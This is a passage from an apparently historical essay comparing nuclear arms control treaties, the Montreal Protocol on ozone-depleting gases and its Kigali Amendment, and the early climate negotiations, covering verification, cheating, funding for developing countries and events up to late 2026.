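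To carry this out, the two governments gave each other lists of every such missile, launcher and base. Inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the bases, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and could return at short notice for thirteen years. American inspectors also lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. The factory made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but part of it looked very similar to part of a banned missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.

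The total ban on medium-range missiles made inspection easier, because a single missile in the wrong place was a violation and inspectors did not have to keep an exact count. Their checks also did not have to be perfect, because both sides still had thousands of long-range warheads and a few hidden medium-range missiles would have changed very little. The total abolition of nuclear weapons proposed in 1946 would have required perfect checks.

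Gorbachev was largely responsible for the change in Moscow. He wanted to cut military spending and was opening up Soviet society in other ways, and once inspections no longer threatened his programme, the Soviet government had much less reason to object to them. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any site at any time, but when Moscow showed itself willing, Washington settled for less because it did not want Soviet officers touring its own weapons plants and intelligence sites.

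The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 applied these methods to long-range weapons. Each side could keep up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, with no more than 1,540 of those warheads on the heaviest missiles. The two sides exchanged detailed data every six months, told each other when they moved or scrapped weapons, shared the radio signals from missile tests, and allowed about a dozen kinds of inspection. Inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads, which satellites could not do.

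### Growth and cheating under the treaties

The arsenals grew for much of the period despite arms control. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile rose from about 15,000 nuclear weapons in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986. The two countries still had some 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud. SALT I limited launchers, and both sides responded by putting more warheads on each one.

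Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. To destroy all 1,054 American silos with single-warhead missiles, the Soviet Union would have needed 2,108 missiles, more than the agreement allowed it on land. With ten warheads on each missile, it needed only 211, and by the early 1980s it had 308 missiles of about that capacity. American submarines would have survived to strike back, so a first strike would still have been suicidal. Even so, limiting only launchers had left the silos more exposed to a surprise attack, nearly the opposite of what Schelling and Halperin wanted from arms control.

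The Soviet Union also cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, even though it was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. After signing, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

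The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and satellites were little help because, from above, a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. This did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same, and some scientists at Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organization, later recalled assuming that the Americans were lying too.

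The United States discovered a second violation much sooner. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In 1989 they conceded that it was a violation and agreed to take it down. The radar never went into operation, but the admission had taken six years and a change of leadership. Throughout that time, American critics of arms control cited the radar as proof that Moscow could not be trusted.

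Defenders of the treaties reply that both sides mostly kept to the limits on weapons that could be counted. The Soviet Union stopped adding 200 land-based missiles a year and scrapped older launchers and submarines to make room for new ones. Neither country built nationwide missile defences, which would have given the other a reason to build even more missiles. Military planners also knew roughly the largest force they might face, so they did not have to prepare for the worst they could imagine.

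This is a good reply for launchers, and Krasnoyarsk supports it, since the United States found that violation early. It does not cover biological weapons, which nobody could count, or warheads before 1987. It is also unclear how much the treaties contributed to the deep cuts that followed. The United States and Russia now have around 4,000 warheads each, more than 85 per cent fewer than at the end of the Cold War, but the cuts began as the rivalry was ending. START I made them orderly and visible, though Gorbachev might have made many of them without it.

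### The treaties lapse

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. President George W. Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had not been a concern when the treaty was signed in 1972. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It later built new weapons designed to get past American defences.

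The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. Since 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and said that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side could use them to check these accusations. The Trump administration also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such missiles without limit.

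That left New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. It limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat. Russia also stopped sending data, though both governments said they still respected the limits. Verification was roughly back to where it had been in 1972, relying on satellites, which cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

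In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", and Thomas DiNanno, one of his senior officials, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). DiNanno meant that it left out China. China has an estimated 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Moscow says that if China joins, Britain and France should too.

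A third large arsenal makes it much harder to agree on warhead limits. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China have together, so that it could face both at once, while Russia wants at least as many as the United States. Both can be satisfied only if China has none. Three rivals cannot each match the other two combined, so the equal limits that two rivals can accept would not make all three safe.

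So far the lapse has not set off a sudden build-up. On the day the treaty ended, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, suspended since 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned down talks under present conditions. Experts quoted in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* thought each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

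On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In the last of their declaration's four points, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said the three countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

It sets no limits and no timetable. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the words alone are a poor guide to what states will do next. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports one small change in Xi's statement before the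 meeting. He called for nuclear weapons to be abolished over time but did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

China may have left the condition out to be polite to its guests. Trump said that same morning the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

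## 1974–2026: How the ozone agreement brought in opposed systems and poorer countries

The Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol in December 1987, three weeks after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The United States and about two dozen other countries had signed the Protocol that September. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, because they destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A country gained no military advantage by having more CFCs than its rivals, so governments mostly argued over money and growth. Poorer countries asked why they should give up a cheap technology that richer ones had used for decades, but every country eventually joined.

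### From a warning to a framework treaty

Chemists developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out what must eventually happen to them. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms (O₃), in two steps:

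Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

At the end the chlorine atom is free again, and it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the surface, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms plants and sea life.

Nobody had measured any such loss in 1974, and manufacturers called the idea speculative. American shoppers turned against spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. These governments acted without waiting for other countries to accept comparable limits, mainly because other propellants were cheap. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, was more cautious, deciding in 1980 to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30 per cent and to stop adding production capacity. Other uses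 of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

Talks on a treaty began in January 1982. The delegates could not agree on limits, so in March 1985 they settled for a framework, the Vienna Convention, which obliged governments to cooperate on research and future measures but did not require any cuts. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the United States, Canada and four Nordic countries proposed a resolution calling for talks on a follow-up agreement with controls.

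In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Computer models of the time had predicted nothing like it. American satellites had recorded the same loss, but quality-control software had flagged the readings as errors, according to the essay *Lessons from Ozone*. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public and made the danger easy to picture. The strongest evidence that CFCs had caused the hole came from aircraft measurements in the autumn of 1987, and the researchers announced their results two weeks after the signing in Montreal. Governments therefore agreed to their first cuts on the basis of a theory that most scientists accepted, but without proof that CFCs had caused the hole.

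### The United States against the European Community

The hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, most of whose members were American allies. Each began by proposing what it had already done at home. The Americans and their partners wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the Community wanted a cap on production capacity. The Community's factories were running well below capacity, and under such a cap a factory running at 60 per cent could raise its output by two thirds.

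In late 1986 the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. It had several reasons to go further than the Europeans. An environmental group had sued to force the government to regulate CFCs, and members of Congress were drafting bills to limit imports from countries without comparable rules. American manufacturers feared they would soon face limits that their European competitors did not, so they preferred a treaty to a purely American law. Government economists also expected the health benefits to far exceed the costs. Some of Reagan's cabinet disagreed, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people should wear hats and sunglasses instead.

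Britain, France and Italy had large CFC producers and resisted deep cuts, while West Germany, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands favoured them. The European Community's rotating presidency passed from Britain to Belgium in January 1987, which helped the countries that favoured deep cuts. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, held closed meetings with the heads of the main delegations and proposed his own compromises. The final agreement required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs.

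The two sides also disagreed about what to limit. The Community exported a large share of its CFCs. A limit on production alone would have stopped other producers from expanding to compete for its export customers, and left importing countries dependent on a shrinking supply. The negotiators limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 5 and exports 30 consumes 75. To cut both by half, it would have to reduce production to 50 tonnes and consumption to 37.5, though the treaty allowed slightly more production to supply developing countries.

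The treaty weights each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, one of the most common of these gases. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes. Countries had to cut the weighted total for the group, but could choose which gases to cut first. This suited Japan, whose electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and had few alternatives. Japan could keep using more CFC-113 for a time by cutting other CFCs faster.

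Under the 1987 terms, industrial countries had to freeze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. They also had to freeze consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The Protocol would take effect once 11 states with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to start cutting while most of the other large users stayed out. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

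### A clause for the Soviet plan

The Soviet Union's main objection concerned its five-year plan for 1986 to 1990, which had the force of law and provided for new CFC factories. The treaty measured cuts from 1986, before those factories would be running. Article 2.6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* solved the problem without naming any country, by letting an industrial country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline. The country had to have begun or contracted for the factories before 16 September 1987, and its national legislation had to have provided for them before 1987. It also had to complete them by 31 December 1990, the last day of the Soviet plan, and the additions could not take its consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

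The Soviet Union had about 280 million people, so the clause would have let it reach at most 140,000 tonnes, or half a kilogram per person. That was roughly an eighth of world consumption at the time. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. The exception was therefore large enough to matter to the Soviet Union, but it had a ceiling and a deadline, and Soviet production still had to fall later from the higher baseline.

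Central planning, a main source of conflict between the two systems, caused only a scheduling problem in the ozone agreement. The treaty was easier for the Soviet government to accept because each party reports its own production and trade figures, so the government did not have to let foreign inspectors into the country. A false report would have harmed the ozone layer slowly, but would not have left other countries open to attack.

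### How parties tighten the treaty

A 50 per cent cut would not have stopped chlorine from building up, because CFCs last so long. The negotiators knew they might need to go further, and they made the agreement unusually easy to strengthen. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The Stimson Center notes that panel members offered options without advising on policy, and did not represent governments or firms. The technology panel recruited experts from industry, because much of what they knew about new processes had not yet appeared in scientific journals.

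The parties can then "adjust" the cuts for any gas the treaty already covers. They have always sought consensus in practice, but a two-thirds majority can decide if they cannot reach it. In 1987 that majority also had to include countries with at least half of the members' total consumption, which gave the large users great power. Since 1990 it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial ones. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. A government that cannot accept it can only leave the treaty. Adding a new gas still requires a formal amendment, which each government must ratify.

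The rules let governments tighten the CFC schedule twice in five years.

| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs by industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 per cent from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent by 1995, 85 per cent by 1997, all by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent by 1994, all by 1996 |

The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The consolidated treaty text in *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) lists further changes at meetings from Vienna in 1995 to Quito in 2018. SALT had no comparable procedure, so the American and Soviet governments had to negotiate and approve each new limit separately, and SALT II was still before the US Senate when the politics changed.

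Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from these countries. The treaty also set a timetable for banning imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. In 1993 the parties decided that it was impractical to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards. An outsider could escape the restrictions by proving that it kept to the same limits. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that only 15 countries or firms made these chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern, so most users had few places to buy them. Each new member also left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners.

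Article 5 gave developing countries a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed under that limit during the delay. The limit was so generous that growth within it could have offset much of the treaty's benefit. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole world would save by halving its use of CFCs. Nobody expected them to reach that level in ten years, but their potential use meant that a treaty among industrial countries could not solve the problem for long.

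### DuPont changes its position

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable science showed that they endangered health by damaging ozone. It also began to look for substitutes, but largely gave up around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely. The most promising substitutes cost more to make, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs remained legal.

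In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, the American industry's trade association said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont went a little further and supported worldwide limits. DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment.

One common explanation for the treaty is that DuPont already had replacements and wanted governments to ban CFCs. The company had reason to want a ban, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, the replacements would sell at higher prices, and its research gave it a good chance of beating smaller competitors. People who accept this explanation conclude that the treaty was easy because the technical problem was nearly solved.

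*Lessons from Ozone* concludes instead that regulation came first and made substitutes practical. It points out that DuPont had argued for years that workable substitutes were impossible, then announced them shortly after the Protocol was signed. The Stimson Center likewise says that companies changed strategy and researched alternatives once they saw that controls were inevitable.

The dates mostly support the second account for refrigeration. Chemists already knew of HFC-134a, the gas that later replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and in car air conditioners, but in 1987 nobody was making it on a commercial scale and companies had not finished testing whether it was safe to breathe. Factories began producing it in quantity in the early 1990s. DuPont's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from a ban. On 4 March 1988, six months after the treaty, its chairman wrote to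 three American senators refusing to stop making CFCs and saying that the science did not justify stopping. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were on sale before any government acted. In electronics, many replacements came from companies that used CFCs rather than those that made them. Some switched to water or to solvents from orange peel, and others found that they could solder circuit boards without cleaning them afterwards. Governments in 1987 could therefore see that CFCs were easy to replace in some uses, and could reasonably forecast replacements for the others, but could not be certain of the cost. The treaty created a market for the forecast replacements, but it would have done much less if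 no candidate chemicals had existed, because a promise of customers alone cannot produce a working technology.

### China and India ask who will pay

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They had caused very little of the damage. China used less than a tenth of a kilogram of CFCs per person a year, and India used far less than that. Both governments wanted many more of their people to own refrigerators, and both had invested in CFC factories. If they joined, they would have to replace new equipment with something more expensive, and probably buy it from the same Western companies that had profited from the old gases. India especially worried about becoming dependent on foreign technology, according to the Stimson Center.

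These objections were about development goals and had little to do with ideology. China, a communist state, and India, a democracy, made nearly the same demands even though they had fought a border war in 1962. The ten-year delay did not satisfy either country, because it postponed the cost but did not determine who would pay it.

Industrial countries also had a reason to bargain, because their own cuts would be wasted if China and India, with over a third of the world's population, built their refrigeration industries on CFCs. At a conference in London in March 1989, the Chinese and Indian delegations insisted that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to repair it. In May, members of the treaty met in Helsinki, called for an end to CFCs by 2000, and agreed to work on a way to fund the change in poorer countries.

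The American government was the main obstacle to new money. It feared that an ozone fund would set a precedent for a climate fund, which would cost far more. In the spring of 1990 it said that existing World Bank money should be enough. It changed its position in June under pressure from allies, members of Congress and parts of the chemical industry. In the agreement, it obtained wording that the arrangement did not prejudge funding for other environmental problems.

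The parties met in London later that month and set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries would contribute $160 million over its first three years, plus $40 million if China joined and another $40 million if India did, for a total of up to $240 million. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Each could see beforehand how much its membership would add to the fund, and donors had to pay the extra $40 million only if that country joined.

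The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a company or government must spend beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory was going to buy a new production line for $5 million and a CFC-free line costs $6 million, the fund covers the extra $1 million. It also pays for training and for offices to run import licensing. In 1999 its committee approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to phase out their remaining CFC production. The payments depended on independent checks that output had fallen.

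Donor and recipient countries both have a say in how the fund spends its money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from industrial ones, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group. Either group can therefore block a decision, such as a project that donors consider wasteful or conditions that recipients think unfair. At the London meeting, the parties also wrote into Article 5 that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could report this, and the other parties could not treat it as in breach while they considered its case.

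Under the ozone treaty, industrial countries cut first and also paid first, so China and India could watch for years to see whether the others kept their word. Climate diplomats later called this kind of arrangement "common but differentiated responsibilities". In 1946, Baruch and Gromyko had failed to find an order of steps that both could accept. Going first was easier under the ozone treaty because an American refrigerator company that switched chemicals early might lose some sales, but the United States did not become weaker than its rivals.

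*Lessons from Ozone* argues that the fund did more than any other part of the treaty to bring developing countries in. The timing supports this, as China and India had known about the trade restrictions since 1987 and joined only after the London meeting. However, the evidence cannot fully separate the fund's effect from that of the trade restrictions, because the prospects for countries outside the treaty also worsened between 1987 and 1991. The import ban took effect in 1990, bans on products were approaching, and China hoped to export refrigerators. Western companies were also preparing to stop making CFCs, which made it less attractive to keep using them.

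The settlement was incomplete. Companies, not governments, owned most of the patents on substitutes, and the treaty's parties promised only to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on fair terms. Some Indian firms complained that patent holders asked too much or wanted to control the new businesses. China's CFC production rose sharply during the ten-year delay, and by the late 1990s China was the largest producer. But India and China both ended almost all CFC production before their 2010 deadline, so their governments gave up production they had planned to expand. Among the nuclear, ozone and climate cases, this is the closest to a real clash of development goals that ended in agreement.

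The cost was also small by the standards of international politics. By November 2023, the fund had received about $5 billion over more than thirty years, according to the Stimson Center. CFCs mattered to a few industries in China and India, which could keep making refrigerators with other gases, a much smaller change than replacing the power stations that run them.

### Keeping the agreement

The parties to the treaty handle most breaches gently. A committee of ten parties reviews the annual reports, and countries that are falling behind can report themselves, ask for help and agree a new timetable. Russia was the hardest case in the 1990s. Its economy had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and in 1995 it warned that it could not stop using CFCs by 1996. The parties gave it more time and international funding but restricted its exports, and Russian CFC production ended in 2000.

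Staggered deadlines also led to smuggling. In the mid-1990s, companies in China and some other countries could still legally make CFCs, but it was illegal to import new ones into the United States, where millions of older cars still needed them. Smugglers made large profits, often by labelling new gas as recycled. The parties responded in 1997 with a system of import and export licences.

Rich countries also sought exceptions. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a poison that farmers used to sterilise soil, in 2005, but the rules allowed exemptions where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". American strawberry and tomato growers argued that they had no practical alternative, and the United States obtained an exemption for that year of more than a third of its original consumption. The country took another decade to end nearly all such use. A well-organised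 group of producers could still delay a phase-out when they had no profitable substitute.

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which all countries were supposed to have stopped making by 2010. In May 2018 American government scientists reported that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should. Emissions can be roughly estimated from the rate of decline. The atmosphere then held a little over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 2 per cent of it breaks down each year, so with no new emissions the total should fall by about 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 45,000 tonnes, emissions must be about 55,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators leak some CFC-11, but those emissions should have been declining. After allowing for changes in the movement of air, the scientists found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012,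 so somebody was almost certainly making new CFC-11.

That calculation could show a breach but not where it was. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, contacted foam manufacturers in China that summer, and people at 18 companies said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 another group of scientists published measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan. When the wind blew from eastern China, the air contained more CFC-11 than before, and the scientists used weather models to trace it mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's emissions had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, enough to account for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

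The Chinese government said it would punish illegal producers. It inspected foam companies, destroyed some equipment and set up more monitoring, but the illegal production it reported was far too small to explain the measurements. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a year.

The episode mostly counts in the treaty's favour. The breach was discovered without outsiders inspecting a Chinese factory, and a powerful government acted on the evidence within about a year. But the illegal production had gone on for roughly six years before it was traced, about as long as Moscow took to admit to the Krasnoyarsk radar. Such a delay is tolerable for ozone because the damage builds up slowly. Detection was also partly luck, because the monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of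 South America, Africa and Asia have no stations nearby, and scientists never established where the rest of the CFC-11 came from.

At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties could not agree on arrangements for new stations in those regions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office. They had discussed who would pay, who could use the data and who would be liable. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade.

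### Kigali and the substitutes that warm the climate

The gases that replaced CFCs were also harmful. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, so the parties scheduled their phase-out as well and accelerated it in 2007. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne. In 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

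In 2009, two small island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed limiting HFCs under the ozone treaty. Some governments objected that the gases did not harm ozone and belonged in the climate talks. Supporters replied that the ozone treaty already had a method that worked, limiting production at a few factories instead of measuring leaks from millions of appliances. Delegates agreed on the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation and a final all-night session.

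The amendment sets later dates for poorer countries and, for the first time, divides them into groups. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives these start dates and final targets.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut in HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85 per cent by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80 per cent by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and some Gulf states | 2028 | 85 per cent by 2047 |

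China and India no longer asked for the same thing. China had become the largest producer of HFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. India was hotter and poorer, and few of its homes had air conditioning, so it wanted more years of growth before the limits began. Russia and four other former Soviet republics again negotiated easier terms, this time a smaller first cut that began a year later.

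Nearly all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Secretariat. It projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with a world in which HFC use keeps growing quickly. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* lists Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine among the 22 that had not. Trade restrictions on countries outside it do not begin until 2033.

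Money has become harder to raise. Before the 2026 meeting, the treaty's technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica reported. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). According to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, the United States argued in 2025 that the $965 million was too much and that the fund would probably approve little more than half of it. The leftover money partly supports that argument. But China and India joined on the understanding that others would pay the extra costs, and the new budget covers little more than half of the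 panel's lower estimate.

A new gap has also appeared between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and those that scientists measure. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a common HCFC, and the Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy as much of it as practicable. After the 2025 meeting, EIA said that global emissions had fallen but were still well above the total countries had reported. In 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. As with CFC-11, the measurements show that some countries' reports must be wrong, but identifying those countries will be difficult without more monitoring stations.

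The ozone layer is recovering slowly but visibly. By the Secretariat's count, the treaty has ended 99.5 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting substances. The parties' scientific panel concluded in 2022 that, under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization repeated those dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, and added that the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had declined by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The panel's next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

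The size of the hole still varies greatly with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, covering about 27 million square kilometres at its September peak. American scientists blamed an unusually large and stable ring of winds around the Antarctic. They estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). They now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

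## 1990–2001: Climate talks divide countries by duty, and the United States refuses

In February 1991, governments began negotiating a convention on climate change. The main gas they needed to limit was carbon dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. Those fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so a limit on carbon dioxide would affect almost every industry, whereas CFCs had mattered to only a few. Developing countries asked for much the same settlement they had won on ozone, with industrial countries cutting first and paying the extra costs. The United States accepted this in general terms in 1992 but had rejected it by 2001.

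### A debt or a forecast

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends roughly on the total ever emitted. Governments could judge a country by its share of that total, by its emissions in a single year, or by its emissions per person. The table gives rounded estimates for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, leaving out forest clearing.

| Carbon dioxide | United States | China | India | World |
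|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 (billion tonnes) | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 23 |
| Emissions in 2024 (billion tonnes) | 4.9 | 12 | 3.2 | 38 |
| Per person in 1990 (tonnes) | 20 | 2 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Per person in 2024 (tonnes) | 14 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Total from 1850 to 1990 (billion tonnes) | 250 | 45 | 11 | 800 |
| Total from 1850 to 2024 (billion tonnes) | 440 | 285 | 65 | 1,850 |

By 1990 the United States had produced nearly a third of all this carbon dioxide, and China, with more than four times as many people, about 6 per cent. That came to roughly 1,000 tonnes for each American then alive and 40 for each Chinese person. The Chinese and Indian governments believed that industrial countries owed something to poorer ones because they had grown rich on coal and oil, and that equal limits would stop poorer countries from doing the same.

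American senators were more worried about the future. In 1997 Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, predicted that China would be the largest emitter by 2015. It became the largest in about 2006. Between 1990 and 2024 China's annual emissions rose by almost 10 billion tonnes, nearly twice what the United States emitted in 1990, so the increase would have outweighed the cut even if Americans had stopped burning fossil fuels altogether.

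Both sides used the numbers correctly, because past emissions are relevant to who should pay and future emissions to who has to take part. A treaty could in principle have taken both into account, as the ozone treaty had.

### What Article 3.1 means

Under Article 3.1 of the Framework Convention on Climate Change (United Nations, 1992), countries should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore "take the lead". Diplomats shorten this principle to CBDR. It means that every country has a duty to act, but the duties are unequal. Other countries are presumably meant to follow the developed ones, but the article gives no date or test for when. It also uses "should", a weaker word than the "shall" that introduces specific commitments in Article 4.

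The article does not settle whether "responsibility" means duty or blame. Blame for past emissions is also different from capability, the money and technology a country has now. Ukraine in the early 1990s, for example, had burned coal heavily for decades, but its economy was collapsing. Singapore had emitted little and was already richer per person than Portugal. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries held industrial countries responsible for the problem and added that they themselves had less money to spend on it.

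In June 1992, 155 governments signed the convention at the Rio de Janeiro conference. Delegates also adopted a declaration that explicitly linked common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to countries' different contributions to environmental damage. The United States stated for the record that it accepted neither legal liability under that principle nor any reduction in developing countries' duties. It was willing to lead because of its wealth and expertise, but would not accept blame, which might one day support claims for compensation.

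### From a principle to a list

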